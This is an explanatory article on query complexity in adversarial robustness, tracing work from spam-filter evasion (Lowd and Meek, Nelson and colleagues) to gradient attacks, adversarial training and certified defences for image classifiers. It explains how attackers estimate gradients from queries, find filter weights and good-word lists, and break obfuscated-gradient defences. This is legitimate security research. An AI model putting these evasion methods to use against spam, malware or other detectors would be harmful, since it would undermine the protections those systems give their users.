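# Query complexity as a measure of adversarial robustness: query-bounded and unbounded attackers

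## What a query-bounded attacker is

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input. For example, a spam filter labels emails as spam or legitimate, and an image classifier names the object in a photograph. Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can often cause a wrong answer by changing an input slightly. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes.

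A classifier can resist attack because no adversarial example exists near a given input, or because one exists but attackers can't find it with the means they have. The difference matters whenever a classifier runs on someone else's server and an attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. A query is one input and its answer, and an attacker limited to a fixed number of queries is query-bounded. The query complexity of an attack is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds.

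Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that practical work treats the attacker as an actual algorithm, while theoretical work has mostly dealt with whether adversarial examples "merely exist". The difference matters for a user who can only query the classifier. If the user knows the right answer for a particular input, they need one query to learn whether the classifier gets it wrong, but they may need a great many to learn whether it gets *anything close to* that input wrong.

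### Risk and adversarial risk

Write f for the classifier and h(x) for the true label of an input x. To keep things simple, let there be two labels, −1 and +1. An input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, so two inputs have a distance between them. All inputs within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x. The number ε is the perturbation bound, the largest distance by which the attacker may change x. Finally, let X be an input drawn at random from those the classifier ordinarily meets. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, then define the risk and the adversarial risk of f:

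R(f) = P[f(X) ≠ h(X)]

AR(f, ε) = P[some γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ ε gives f(X+γ) ≠ h(X)]

Risk is the ordinary error rate. Adversarial risk is the probability that an ordinary input has an adversarial example within distance ε. Since the perturbation γ may be zero, adversarial risk is never smaller than risk.

For example, suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is +1 from 0.50 upward and −1 below. A trained classifier puts the threshold at 0.53 instead, so it mislabels inputs from 0.50 to 0.53 and its risk is 3%. If ε is 0.01, a downward shift can also flip the classifier's labels for inputs from 0.53 to 0.54, which it otherwise labels correctly, so the adversarial risk is 4%.

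Many papers compare f(X+γ) with f(X) instead of with the true label. That version gives 2% here, because it counts only the inputs within 0.01 of the threshold and leaves out those from 0.50 to 0.52, which the classifier gets wrong whatever the attacker does. A third version compares f(X+γ) with h(X+γ), the true label of the altered input, and gives 5%. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer this version because only it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Under it, a perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of zero, whereas the other two penalise a perfect classifier for every input near the true boundary. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable.

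In practice, the choice among the three comparisons often makes no difference, because they agree when the classifier gets the original input right and the alteration is too small to change the true label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found that evaluations of such attacks generally assume both conditions.

Neither formula models an attacker. AR(f, ε) only requires that a suitable γ exist, and Diochnos and colleagues note that under their definitions, finding the altered input might be computationally infeasible. Adversarial risk is therefore an upper bound, equal to the success rate of an attacker who knows f completely and has unlimited time.

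### Distance, time and queries

Real attackers face up to three limits: how far they may change the input, how long they can compute, and how many queries they can make. An attacker can face any one of these limits without the other two.

The attacker implicit in AR(f, ε) is limited only in distance. This unbounded attacker has the full description of f and can check every point in the ε-ball.

An attacker may be limited only in computing time. Suppose a classifier's code is public, and the classifier errs only on inputs that contain the two prime factors of a huge number printed in that code. Someone with a laptop and a week can change the input however they like and make as many queries as they like, but they will fail unless they can factor the number. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows that a similar limit can apply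 when the attacker makes only small changes to the input. Its classifier accepts an input only if it carries a valid digital signature, so an altered input needs a new signature. Exhaustive search would eventually find one, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast algorithm can.

Suppose a classifier errs on a single input, which its owner chose at random from a million and kept secret. An attacker with infinite computing power and no limit on how far it can change an input gets 100 queries. The chance that one of them hits the bad input is 1 in 10,000. Computing power does not improve this chance, because the attacker has no information about which input is bad.

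Every query takes at least one step of computation, so a limit on computation time also limits the number of queries, though usually to far more than an online service would allow. A query-bounded attacker, however, can compute for as long as they like between queries.

A query limit also matters only if the attacker lacks some information about f. Głuch and Urbanke assume an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of inputs, the true labels and the training method, but not the training data or any random choices made in training. If the method involved no randomness and the attacker also had the data, the attacker could train the same classifier and would need no queries.

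How tight the query limit is depends on the setting. According to Suya and colleagues, queries are usually limited because the provider caps the rate of requests, queries cost money, and sending too many may arouse suspicion. At one extreme they describe, a malware author may have no way to test a program against the victim's scanner before sending it. At the other, an attacker may have the model on their own machine, inside a secure enclave (a protected part of the processor) that hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. The malware author can still try a transfer attack, which means building a substitute model, finding an input that fools it, and hoping the same input fools the target.

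Recent papers on attacks and defences set separate budgets for distance and queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a perturbation budget R and a query budget Q, and *GuidedRay* (2026) does the same with ε and Q. The attacker succeeds only by finding a wrong label within both budgets.

### What the attacker gets to see

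The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to query it. NIST calls the range of cases in between "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system holds up in the worst case, not because they think most real attackers have that access.

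Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, measured by the number of queries. As that number grows without limit, the attacker learns what f outputs everywhere, which for finding errors is as good as knowing f.

Progress along that scale depends on what each query returns. Some classifiers return only the label, while others also return scores that express the model's confidence in each label. Suya and colleagues add an intermediate case, common among commercial services, in which the attacker sees scores for only the few most likely labels.

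Scores help because they change before the label does. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 15%. If a tiny change to the image makes that 79% and 16%, the attacker knows the change was in a useful direction, even though the label is still "cat". Javeri and colleagues describe the standard way to exploit this. Let L(x) be the gap between the top two scores. The attacker picks m random directions u₁, …, u_m, takes a small step of size μ along each, and computes

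(1/m) Σ [(L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)) / μ] uᵢ

Each term is a direction weighted by how steeply the gap rises along it. The average estimates the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, which a white-box attacker could calculate directly. The attacker moves the input in the opposite direction, keeps it within the permitted distance, and repeats. Each estimate takes m + 1 queries.

This does not work with labels alone, since nearly every small step returns the same label as before. Label-only attacks therefore tend to start with an input that already gets the desired wrong label, however little it resembles the original, and move it closer to the original for as long as the wrong label holds. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while the strongest score-based attacks need dozens. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026)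 reports up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks.

### Finding a secret threshold

Suppose the attacker knows that the earlier classifier has a single threshold between 0 and 1, but not that the threshold is 0.53. Queries return only labels.

The attacker submits 0.5 and gets −1, so the threshold is above 0.5. The next query, 0.75, returns +1, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.75. The attacker then tries 0.625 and 0.5625, and both return +1, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.5625. Each query in this binary search halves the remaining interval, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original length.

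After ten queries, the attacker has two points 1/1,024 apart, one on each side of the threshold, and can push inputs to whichever of them gives the wrong label. With ε at 0.01, this fools the classifier on at least 3.9% of inputs, compared with 4% for the unbounded attacker. Because the same ten queries are enough for any number of inputs, a simple boundary gives almost no protection against a query-bounded attacker.

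If the classifier also returns scores, the attacker needs fewer than ten queries. Suppose the classifier computes its confidence p in the label +1 by the common logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−t))), where t is the threshold and k sets how sharply confidence rises. Then log(p/(1−p)) equals k(x−t), which is a straight line in x. Two queries determine this line, which crosses zero at t.

Much of the attacker's speed with labels comes from choosing each query based on the previous answers. An attacker submitting all queries in one batch would need 1,023 evenly spaced points for the same precision. The same arithmetic applies in active learning, the study of algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. In *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 label requests match the accuracy of m labelled examples for threshold classifiers.

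The number of queries needed also depends on the attacker's goal. To attack a single input x, the attacker can query x − ε and x + ε without locating the threshold. If neither gets a wrong label, no point between them will. Two queries are therefore enough for one input, while ten give near-complete success across all inputs. The formal definitions of query complexity from 2020 and 2021 differ on this kind of point. When there are more than two labels, the number also depends on whether the attacker needs a specific wrong label or can use any.

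Binary search shows that ten queries are enough to find the threshold to within 1/1,024, so ten is an upper bound on the number needed. Ten is also a lower bound, meaning that no attacker can succeed every time with fewer. Each answer is one of two labels, so nine answers can come out in at most 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the attacker can name at most 512 different intervals. At a width of 1/1,024 each, these cover no more than half of the range from 0 to 1, and the attacker misses any threshold outside them. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) credits the general argument, which holds for yes-or-no questions of any kind, to work by Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis in 1993.

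Defenders want lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs, but these are much harder to prove than upper bounds. One working attack proves an upper bound, while failed attacks can't prove a lower bound because the next attack may be better. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. Suya and colleagues found an example of how far the best known attack can be from the best possible one. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them, so scores can never increase the true minimum number of queries. Yet when they adapted a leading score-based attack to a classifier that returns only the top label and its confidence, it mostly did worse, with up to 100,000 queries allowed, than an existing attack that uses only the label.

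An attacker can sometimes find a boundary with few queries even when the inputs have many dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke observe that two binary searches are enough to find a straight boundary in the plane, because each search finds one point and two points fix the line. Diochnos and colleagues mention a case with any number of dimensions. Each input is a set of n features, present or absent, and the classifier answers +1 only if every feature on a secret list is present. The attacker starts from the input that has all n features, which always gets +1, and removes each feature on its own. The label changes exactly when the removed feature is on the list. With 1,000 features there are about 10³⁰¹ possible lists, and the attacker can identify the right one with 1,000 queries.

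## 2005–2012: Counting the queries needed to evade a spam filter

Spam filtering was an early practical reason for researchers to count queries. A spammer can open an account with the email provider whose filter they want to beat, send it test messages, and see which ones reach the inbox. Each test message is a query that returns one of two labels.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a spammer who knew the filter completely would best disguise a message. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called such complete knowledge unrealistic and instead let their attacker learn about the filter by sending it test messages. They asked how many test messages an attacker needs to find a disguise that gets past the filter without changing the message much.

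### Minimal and near-minimal cost

Lowd and Meek's attacker has a message xᵃ that they would ideally send, but the filter blocks it. Changing the message makes it less effective. If aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit, then sending x instead of xᵃ costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

In an advertisement, removing the product's name would have a high price and removing most other words a low one. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that passes the filter:

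MAC = min { a(x) : x passes the filter }

An attacker who has unlimited queries but can change a message by at most a fixed distance succeeds exactly when the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is no larger than that distance.

Finding the lowest-cost message that passes the filter may take too many queries, so an attacker may settle for a near-minimal one, which also passes and costs at most (1 + ε) times the minimal adversarial cost (MAC). In this line of work, ε is an accuracy, not a distance. If ε is 0.1, the attacker accepts a message that costs up to 10% more than the minimum.

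Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if some algorithm can find a minimum-cost message that evades any classifier in the family using polynomially many queries, so that the number grows like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. The number may also grow with the length of the classifier's description and of the two messages the attacker starts with, one that the filter blocks and one that passes. They also define a looser version for attackers who accept a message whose cost is close to the minimum. Neither version requires the attacker to learn the whole boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

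Some families of filters are not learnable. Suppose a filter looks at 30 yes-or-no features and lets exactly two messages through. The attacker starts with one of them but would prefer the other. The filter blocks every further query until the attacker happens on that other message among more than a billion possibilities.

### Filters with continuous features

Many spam filters of the time were linear. A linear filter gives each feature a weight wᵢ, adds up the weighted features, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek's attacker can measure the weights using only the filter's labels.

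The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the message that passes. The label must flip at some point, and the feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight. Finding that feature takes at most n queries, where n is the number of features. A binary search on the feature's value then produces a message that only just passes.

The attacker can't learn the absolute size of a weight from labels, because doubling every weight and the threshold changes no label. They therefore set the weight of the feature they found to 1 and measure the others against it. They move that feature one unit further from the boundary, so the message is one point short of being blocked. Then they change each of the other features in turn, taking growing steps until the label flips and using binary search to find where it flipped. A feature that has to move three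 units has a weight of one third. If very large moves in both directions leave the label unchanged, the attacker treats the weight as zero.

The attacker then needs to change only one feature of xᵃ. Suppose the filter blocks a message when 3u + v exceeds 22, and the attacker's message has u = 6 and v = 14. Its score is 32, so it must lose 10 points. Changing u costs 1 per unit and changing v costs 0.2, so each unit of cost lowers the score by 3 points through u or 5 points through v. Lowering v by 10 costs 2, lowering u by 3⅓ costs 3.33, and any mix of the two costs something in between. The attacker therefore picks the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ and runs one last search along it, starting from xᵃ. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any ε above zero, this finds a message that passes the filter at no more than 1 + ε times the minimum cost, using polynomially many queries.

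### Filters that only check which words are present

A word is either in an email or not, so the attacker can't change its value gradually until the filter's label flips. Lowd and Meek show that even determining whether a word's weight ever affects the label, let alone the weight's sign, can be NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

Suppose four words have weights 3, 5, 9 and 14, a fifth has weight 0.5, and the threshold is 17. The fifth word can change the label only if some of the others add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. With a threshold of 16, no combination fits and the fifth word is irrelevant. With hundreds of words, finding such a combination becomes the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. It is hard because of the computing time required, not the number of queries, and would remain hard for someone who knew all the weights.

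However, an attacker doesn't need to settle such questions to find a disguise that changes few words. If every added or removed word counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the legitimate message, treated as a list of changes to xᵃ. It undoes any unnecessary change, replaces any two changes with a single new one if the result still passes, and stops when neither step works.

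To see why this ends within a factor of 2, suppose that 10 changes would be enough but the attacker is stuck at 21. The 10 changes together lower the score by at least the required amount, so the best of them contributes at least a tenth of it. None of the 21 can be dropped, so any 20 of them fall short of the required amount. Split those 20 into ten pairs, and at least one pair contributes less than a tenth. The attacker could have swapped that pair for the one good change, so they weren't stuck after all. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both lists.)

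### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tried this algorithm on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labeled by hand. They trained two kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, with almost 290,000 features each, and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

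| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
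| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The disguises were closer to the minimum size than the theory guarantees. The worst was 1.5 times the minimum, and in every setting at least half were within 17% of it. Against naive Bayes, the longer word list took about ten times as many queries as the list of common words but only reduced the median disguise from 34 words to 23.

These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. The attacker could swap only words in the body of the email, and sometimes other features decided the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this.

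A quarter of a million test emails is a lot to disguise one message, but spammers can reuse what they learn. In Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the attacker looks for a list of innocent-sounding words that, added to each message, gets half of currently blocked spam through. An attacker who made no queries and only compared word frequencies in public texts and public spam needed 112 added words against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter.

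Querying the filter made these lists much shorter. The attacker took a message that the filter only just blocked, added dictionary words one at a time, and kept those that got it through. After about 3,100 queries, 59 words were enough against naive Bayes, and after about 4,300 queries, 20 were enough against maximum entropy. Searching for the strongest words reduced the lists to 29 and 9 words, but took between 60,000 and 70,000 queries.

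How many queries are worth making depends on how much mail they help get past the filter. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was easier to evade with queries. More of its words had large weights, so an attacker needed fewer words to disguise a message.

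Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The word lists made the filters block between 63% and almost 100% less spam. After retraining on disguised messages, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack. This recovery lasts only while the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### Evasion without finding the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features reconstructs nearly the whole boundary, which is practical only because a linear boundary is simple. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that the attacker does not need to reconstruct the boundary.

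They study classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Linear filters qualify, and so do detectors that flag everything outside a sphere of normal behaviour. Reconstructing a convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, D. Finding one message that passes the filter and is close to what the spammer wanted to send can take far fewer.

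Suppose the blocked side is convex and cost is the weighted sum of changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. The messages with cost at most C then form a diamond around xᵃ with 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature has changed, either up or down. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks the rest of the diamond because the blocked side is convex, so no message with cost C or less can pass. If a corner passes, the attacker has a disguise with cost C. 2D queries are therefore enough to tell whether the minimum cost is above C.

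The attacker can then run a binary search on C, which takes L steps. An attacker who knows only that the minimum lies between 1 and 25,000 can find it to within 1% in ten steps. Each step tests the geometric mean of the current limits, so the first test is at about 158.

Testing all D directions at each of the L steps of a binary search takes on the order of L·D queries. Nelson and colleagues reduce this by having the attacker run about √L steps along one direction before testing the others at the highest cost found to be blocked. If the filter blocks them all, the search has advanced about √L steps at once. If one passes, the attacker can discard every direction blocked at that cost, since those directions contain no cheaper disguise. The total is on the order of L + √L·D queries.

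They also prove a lower bound on the order of L + D. With 1,000 features and 10 search steps, and ignoring constants, the numbers are:

- L·D = 10,000 queries for testing every corner at every step
- L + √L·D ≈ 3,170 queries for the improved search
- L + D = 1,010 queries for the lower bound

The constants matter here, however. With those from the proofs, the simple search is guaranteed to need at most 20,000 queries and the improved one at most 18,010, and the lower bound is 1,000.

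The lower bound holds for an attacker with unlimited computing power. The part that depends on D comes from the geometry of the space. With three features, for example, two queries and xᵃ lie in one plane. Even if the filter blocks both queries, the attacker learns nothing about how far the blocked region extends at right angles to that plane. The region might be thick, so that every disguise requires a large change to xᵃ, or thin, so that a small change off the plane is enough. No single message is near-minimal in both cases. The same argument works for any D when the attacker makes fewer than D queries.

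If the messages that the filter classifies as legitimate form a convex set, a disguise that requires only small changes need not lie at a corner of the diamond. The best method Nelson and colleagues found for this case is a random search that takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the number of features. This is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it comes to about 10¹⁵ queries.

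### Distances that make evasion hard

How cost is measured can matter even more. In a longer paper, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, replace the sum of changes with other distances. For ordinary straight-line distance and a convex blocked side, they prove that every algorithm needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where α = (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1)

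For an attacker who wants to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum, ε = 1 and α = 4/3. With 1,000 features, the bound is then about 10⁶² queries. Nelson and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for an attacker who measures cost by the largest change to any single feature and wants to get within a factor of less than 2.

The reason is that a ball is round, so a region with few corners leaves large parts of it uncovered. Blocked queries guarantee only that the filter blocks the region they span, so a disguise that changes the message only slightly could be in any uncovered part. The number of queries needed to cover the ball grows exponentially with D.

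These bounds apply to the hardest classifiers with a convex blocked side, and many others are easy to evade. An attacker can reconstruct a linear boundary with roughly L·D queries and then calculate the closest disguise under any distance measure. An attacker who accepts a looser approximation can test only the 2D corners of the diamond and get within a factor of about √D of the minimum straight-line distance. With 1,000 features, this search gets within a factor of 32 in some thousands of queries, while getting within a factor of 2 can take 10⁶².

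### Lower bounds as evidence of security

Also in 2010, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues argued in *Classifier Evasion* that a defender should choose realistic costs and a realistic limit on the number of probes, their word for queries. If near-optimal evasion provably takes more probes than that limit, they regard this as "significant evidence of effective security".

This was an early argument for treating query complexity as a measure of robustness. It depends partly on the attacker needing a near-minimal disguise, since a spammer who can tolerate a clumsy message may be satisfied with the factor of 32.

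The other is that the attacker doesn't know which member of the family they face. Nelson and colleagues note that a family with only one member takes no queries to evade, because the attacker can work out the evasion offline. A bound of 10⁶² queries for a family therefore gives no protection to a member whose details have leaked.

Real attackers also face obstacles that the theory leaves out. They may not know which features the filter uses, and they can submit only real emails, whereas the algorithms query arbitrary points in feature space, including some that no email could produce.

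### Randomised filters

The algorithms above all assume that the filter always gives the same message the same label. Biggio and colleagues had proposed making the labels partly random, arguing that an attacker would then learn less from each query.

Lowd and Meek had already expressed doubts about adding noise to a filter's answers in their paper on good words. If a filter gives the wrong label with a fixed probability, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. For example, if each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker then needs five times as many queries, but the filter mislabels a tenth of everyone's mail. Adding noise only near the boundary would cause fewer errors, but might show the attacker where the boundary is.

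In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues left open whether randomised classifiers provably take more queries to evade. Vorobeychik and Li took up the question in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014) by looking at how well an attacker can copy a filter.

Vorobeychik and Li begin with filters that aren't random. The defender trains a filter using a method that reliably finds good classifiers in some family. The attacker collects the filter's labels on ordinary messages and runs the same method on them. A perfect fit exists because the filter belongs to the family, and with enough data the attacker can make a copy as close to it as they like. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any filter that a defender can learn efficiently.

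That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the copy only has to agree with the filter on almost all *ordinary* messages. The classifier described earlier errs on a single secret input out of a million. A copy that never errs matches it on 99.9999% of inputs but doesn't help an attacker find the secret one.

Suppose the defender randomises, using one classifier with probability p and another the rest of the time, and the two disagree on a fraction Δ of messages. However much data the attacker has, their best copy is wrong on a fraction Δ · min{p, 1 − p} of messages. This error is largest when p = 1/2.

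Two accurate classifiers can't disagree much. If their error rates are 3% and 4%, then Δ is at most 7% and the copy is wrong at most 3.5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li also model an attacker who tailors a message to fool one of the two classifiers. The message always works when the filter uses that classifier and works with probability 1 − Δ when it uses the other. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin, the attack succeeds at least 96.5% of the time. The fair coin is still the defender's best choice against such targeted attacks. Against indiscriminate ones, Vorobeychik and Li find that it is usually better to use the more accurate classifier every time.

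This settles how much an attacker can learn in the long run but does not give a minimum number of queries for evading a randomised filter. Later researchers returned to randomness as a defence for image classifiers.

### No training process and no typical message

The bounds from 2005 to 2012 apply to whole families of classifiers. Nelson and colleagues call the learning method and the training data "irrelevant" because the attacker faces a fixed classifier. A defender therefore cannot use the bounds to choose a training method. Lowd and Meek's theorems give naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters the same guarantee because both are linear, but in the Hotmail experiment, the median number of queries needed to evade naive Bayes was more than twice that for maximum entropy with every word list.

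The theory also assumes no distribution of messages. Lowd and Meek deliberately leave one out because their attacker cares about one particular message, not typical mail. But without a distribution, nobody can say what share of messages could be disguised with only small changes, or with a given number of queries. Vorobeychik and Li assume a distribution, but they use it to measure how good a copy of the filter is, not how many queries evasion takes.

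Leaving training out of query complexity also omits part of what attackers may know. An attacker might know the training algorithm and have samples like the defender's, a case that *Classifier Evasion* lists as an open problem. Such an attacker could train their own classifier and use it to choose queries. The training process became part of query complexity only with the definitions of 2020 and 2021.

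## 2013–2019: Attackers limited only by distance

The spammers of 2005 had to send test messages because they couldn't see inside the filter. From 2013, much of the research on evasion assumed the attacker had full access to the classifier and limited only how far the attacker could move an input.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier evasion methods worked only on linear filters and filters for which one class forms a convex region. Their attack works on any classifier that computes a score with a usable gradient and flags an input when the score is high enough. The attacker calculates the gradient and moves the input in the opposite direction to lower the score, staying within a maximum distance of the original.

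The attack easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Some simulated attackers knew the detector completely. Others knew only its type and the features it used, so they collected example files, trained a substitute detector and followed the substitute's gradient. Such an attacker does best to label the examples by querying the real detector, and the number of examples is then a query budget.

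Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see.

Random changes were far less effective than targeted ones. One small network for handwritten digits got every training image wrong after targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a 0-to-1 scale, but random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. An attacker who only guesses could therefore make a great many queries without success, while one who knows the network can calculate which changes to make.

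Some of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. The share that did ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Because of such transfer attacks, keeping a network's weights secret protects it only partly.

Together, these results made queries seem unimportant. Researchers had the weights of the networks they studied and could follow the gradient directly. The changes were surprisingly small, so distance became the natural thing to limit.

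### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the distance limit into a goal for training. Let θ be the network's weights and L a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an input X with true label Y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues first let an attacker make each input as bad as possible:

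min over θ of E[ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + γ, Y) ]

If L were 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expectation would equal the adversarial risk AR(f, ε). In practice, training uses a smoother loss so that gradient descent can minimize it.

The inner maximum is an attack. Mądry and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. Their attack, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Adversarial training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

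Nobody can be sure the attack finds the true maximum. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a test image and reached similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and compared this to cryptography, which provides security only against attackers with limited computing time. They wanted to defend against an unbounded attacker but had evidence only about attackers who follow gradients.

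On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack with full knowledge and 64% against transfer attacks. Withholding the weights therefore raised accuracy by 18 percentage points against the attacks of the time, though the transfer attackers also could not query the network.

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate for an input x and a radius r proves that the classifier gives the same label to every input within distance r of x. This holds whatever the attacker knows and however many queries they make. The label may still be wrong, and the certificate covers only changes that are small under the chosen measure of distance. A person would hardly notice an image shifted by one pixel, but the shift usually exceeds r.

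Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for a given r. The true accuracy against an unbounded attacker lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

For neural networks in general, finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, avoids the problem by certifying a modified classifier. To label x, the modified classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. With two labels, let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the more common one. The label then stays the same within straight-line distance

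R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.64. If 99% agree, it is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst-case classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, which moves when x moves. A given move does the most damage when the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to it. If a fraction p of the cloud is on the near side of that boundary, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and the majority changes only when x crosses it. With any other classifier that has the same p, x can move at least as far before the majority changes.

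In practice, the defender has to estimate p by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise would extend the radius but also make the input harder to classify.

### Whether to assume that the attacker knows everything

Cryptographers design ciphers assuming the enemy knows everything except the key, because designs tend to leak. Classifiers can leak too, and some developers publish their weights, so a defence that depends on secrecy can fail all at once.

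Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can easily look strong just by hiding the gradient. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. They broke six of these completely and one partly, under the rules set out in each defence's paper. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which both used adversarial training.

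One of the broken defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of about ten binary digits, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forward but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

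Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over those choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Comparing attackers with different knowledge can expose this kind of mistake. Extra knowledge, like extra scores, should never make an attacker do worse. Yet after adding adversarial training to the switch defence, its designers reported 80% accuracy against attackers with full knowledge and only 67% against transferred examples. The full-knowledge attack was evidently too weak, and a better one cut accuracy to 30%.

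Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computing power. They argue that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are more willing to let the defender keep secrets, but they would give the attacker at least the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to make queries.

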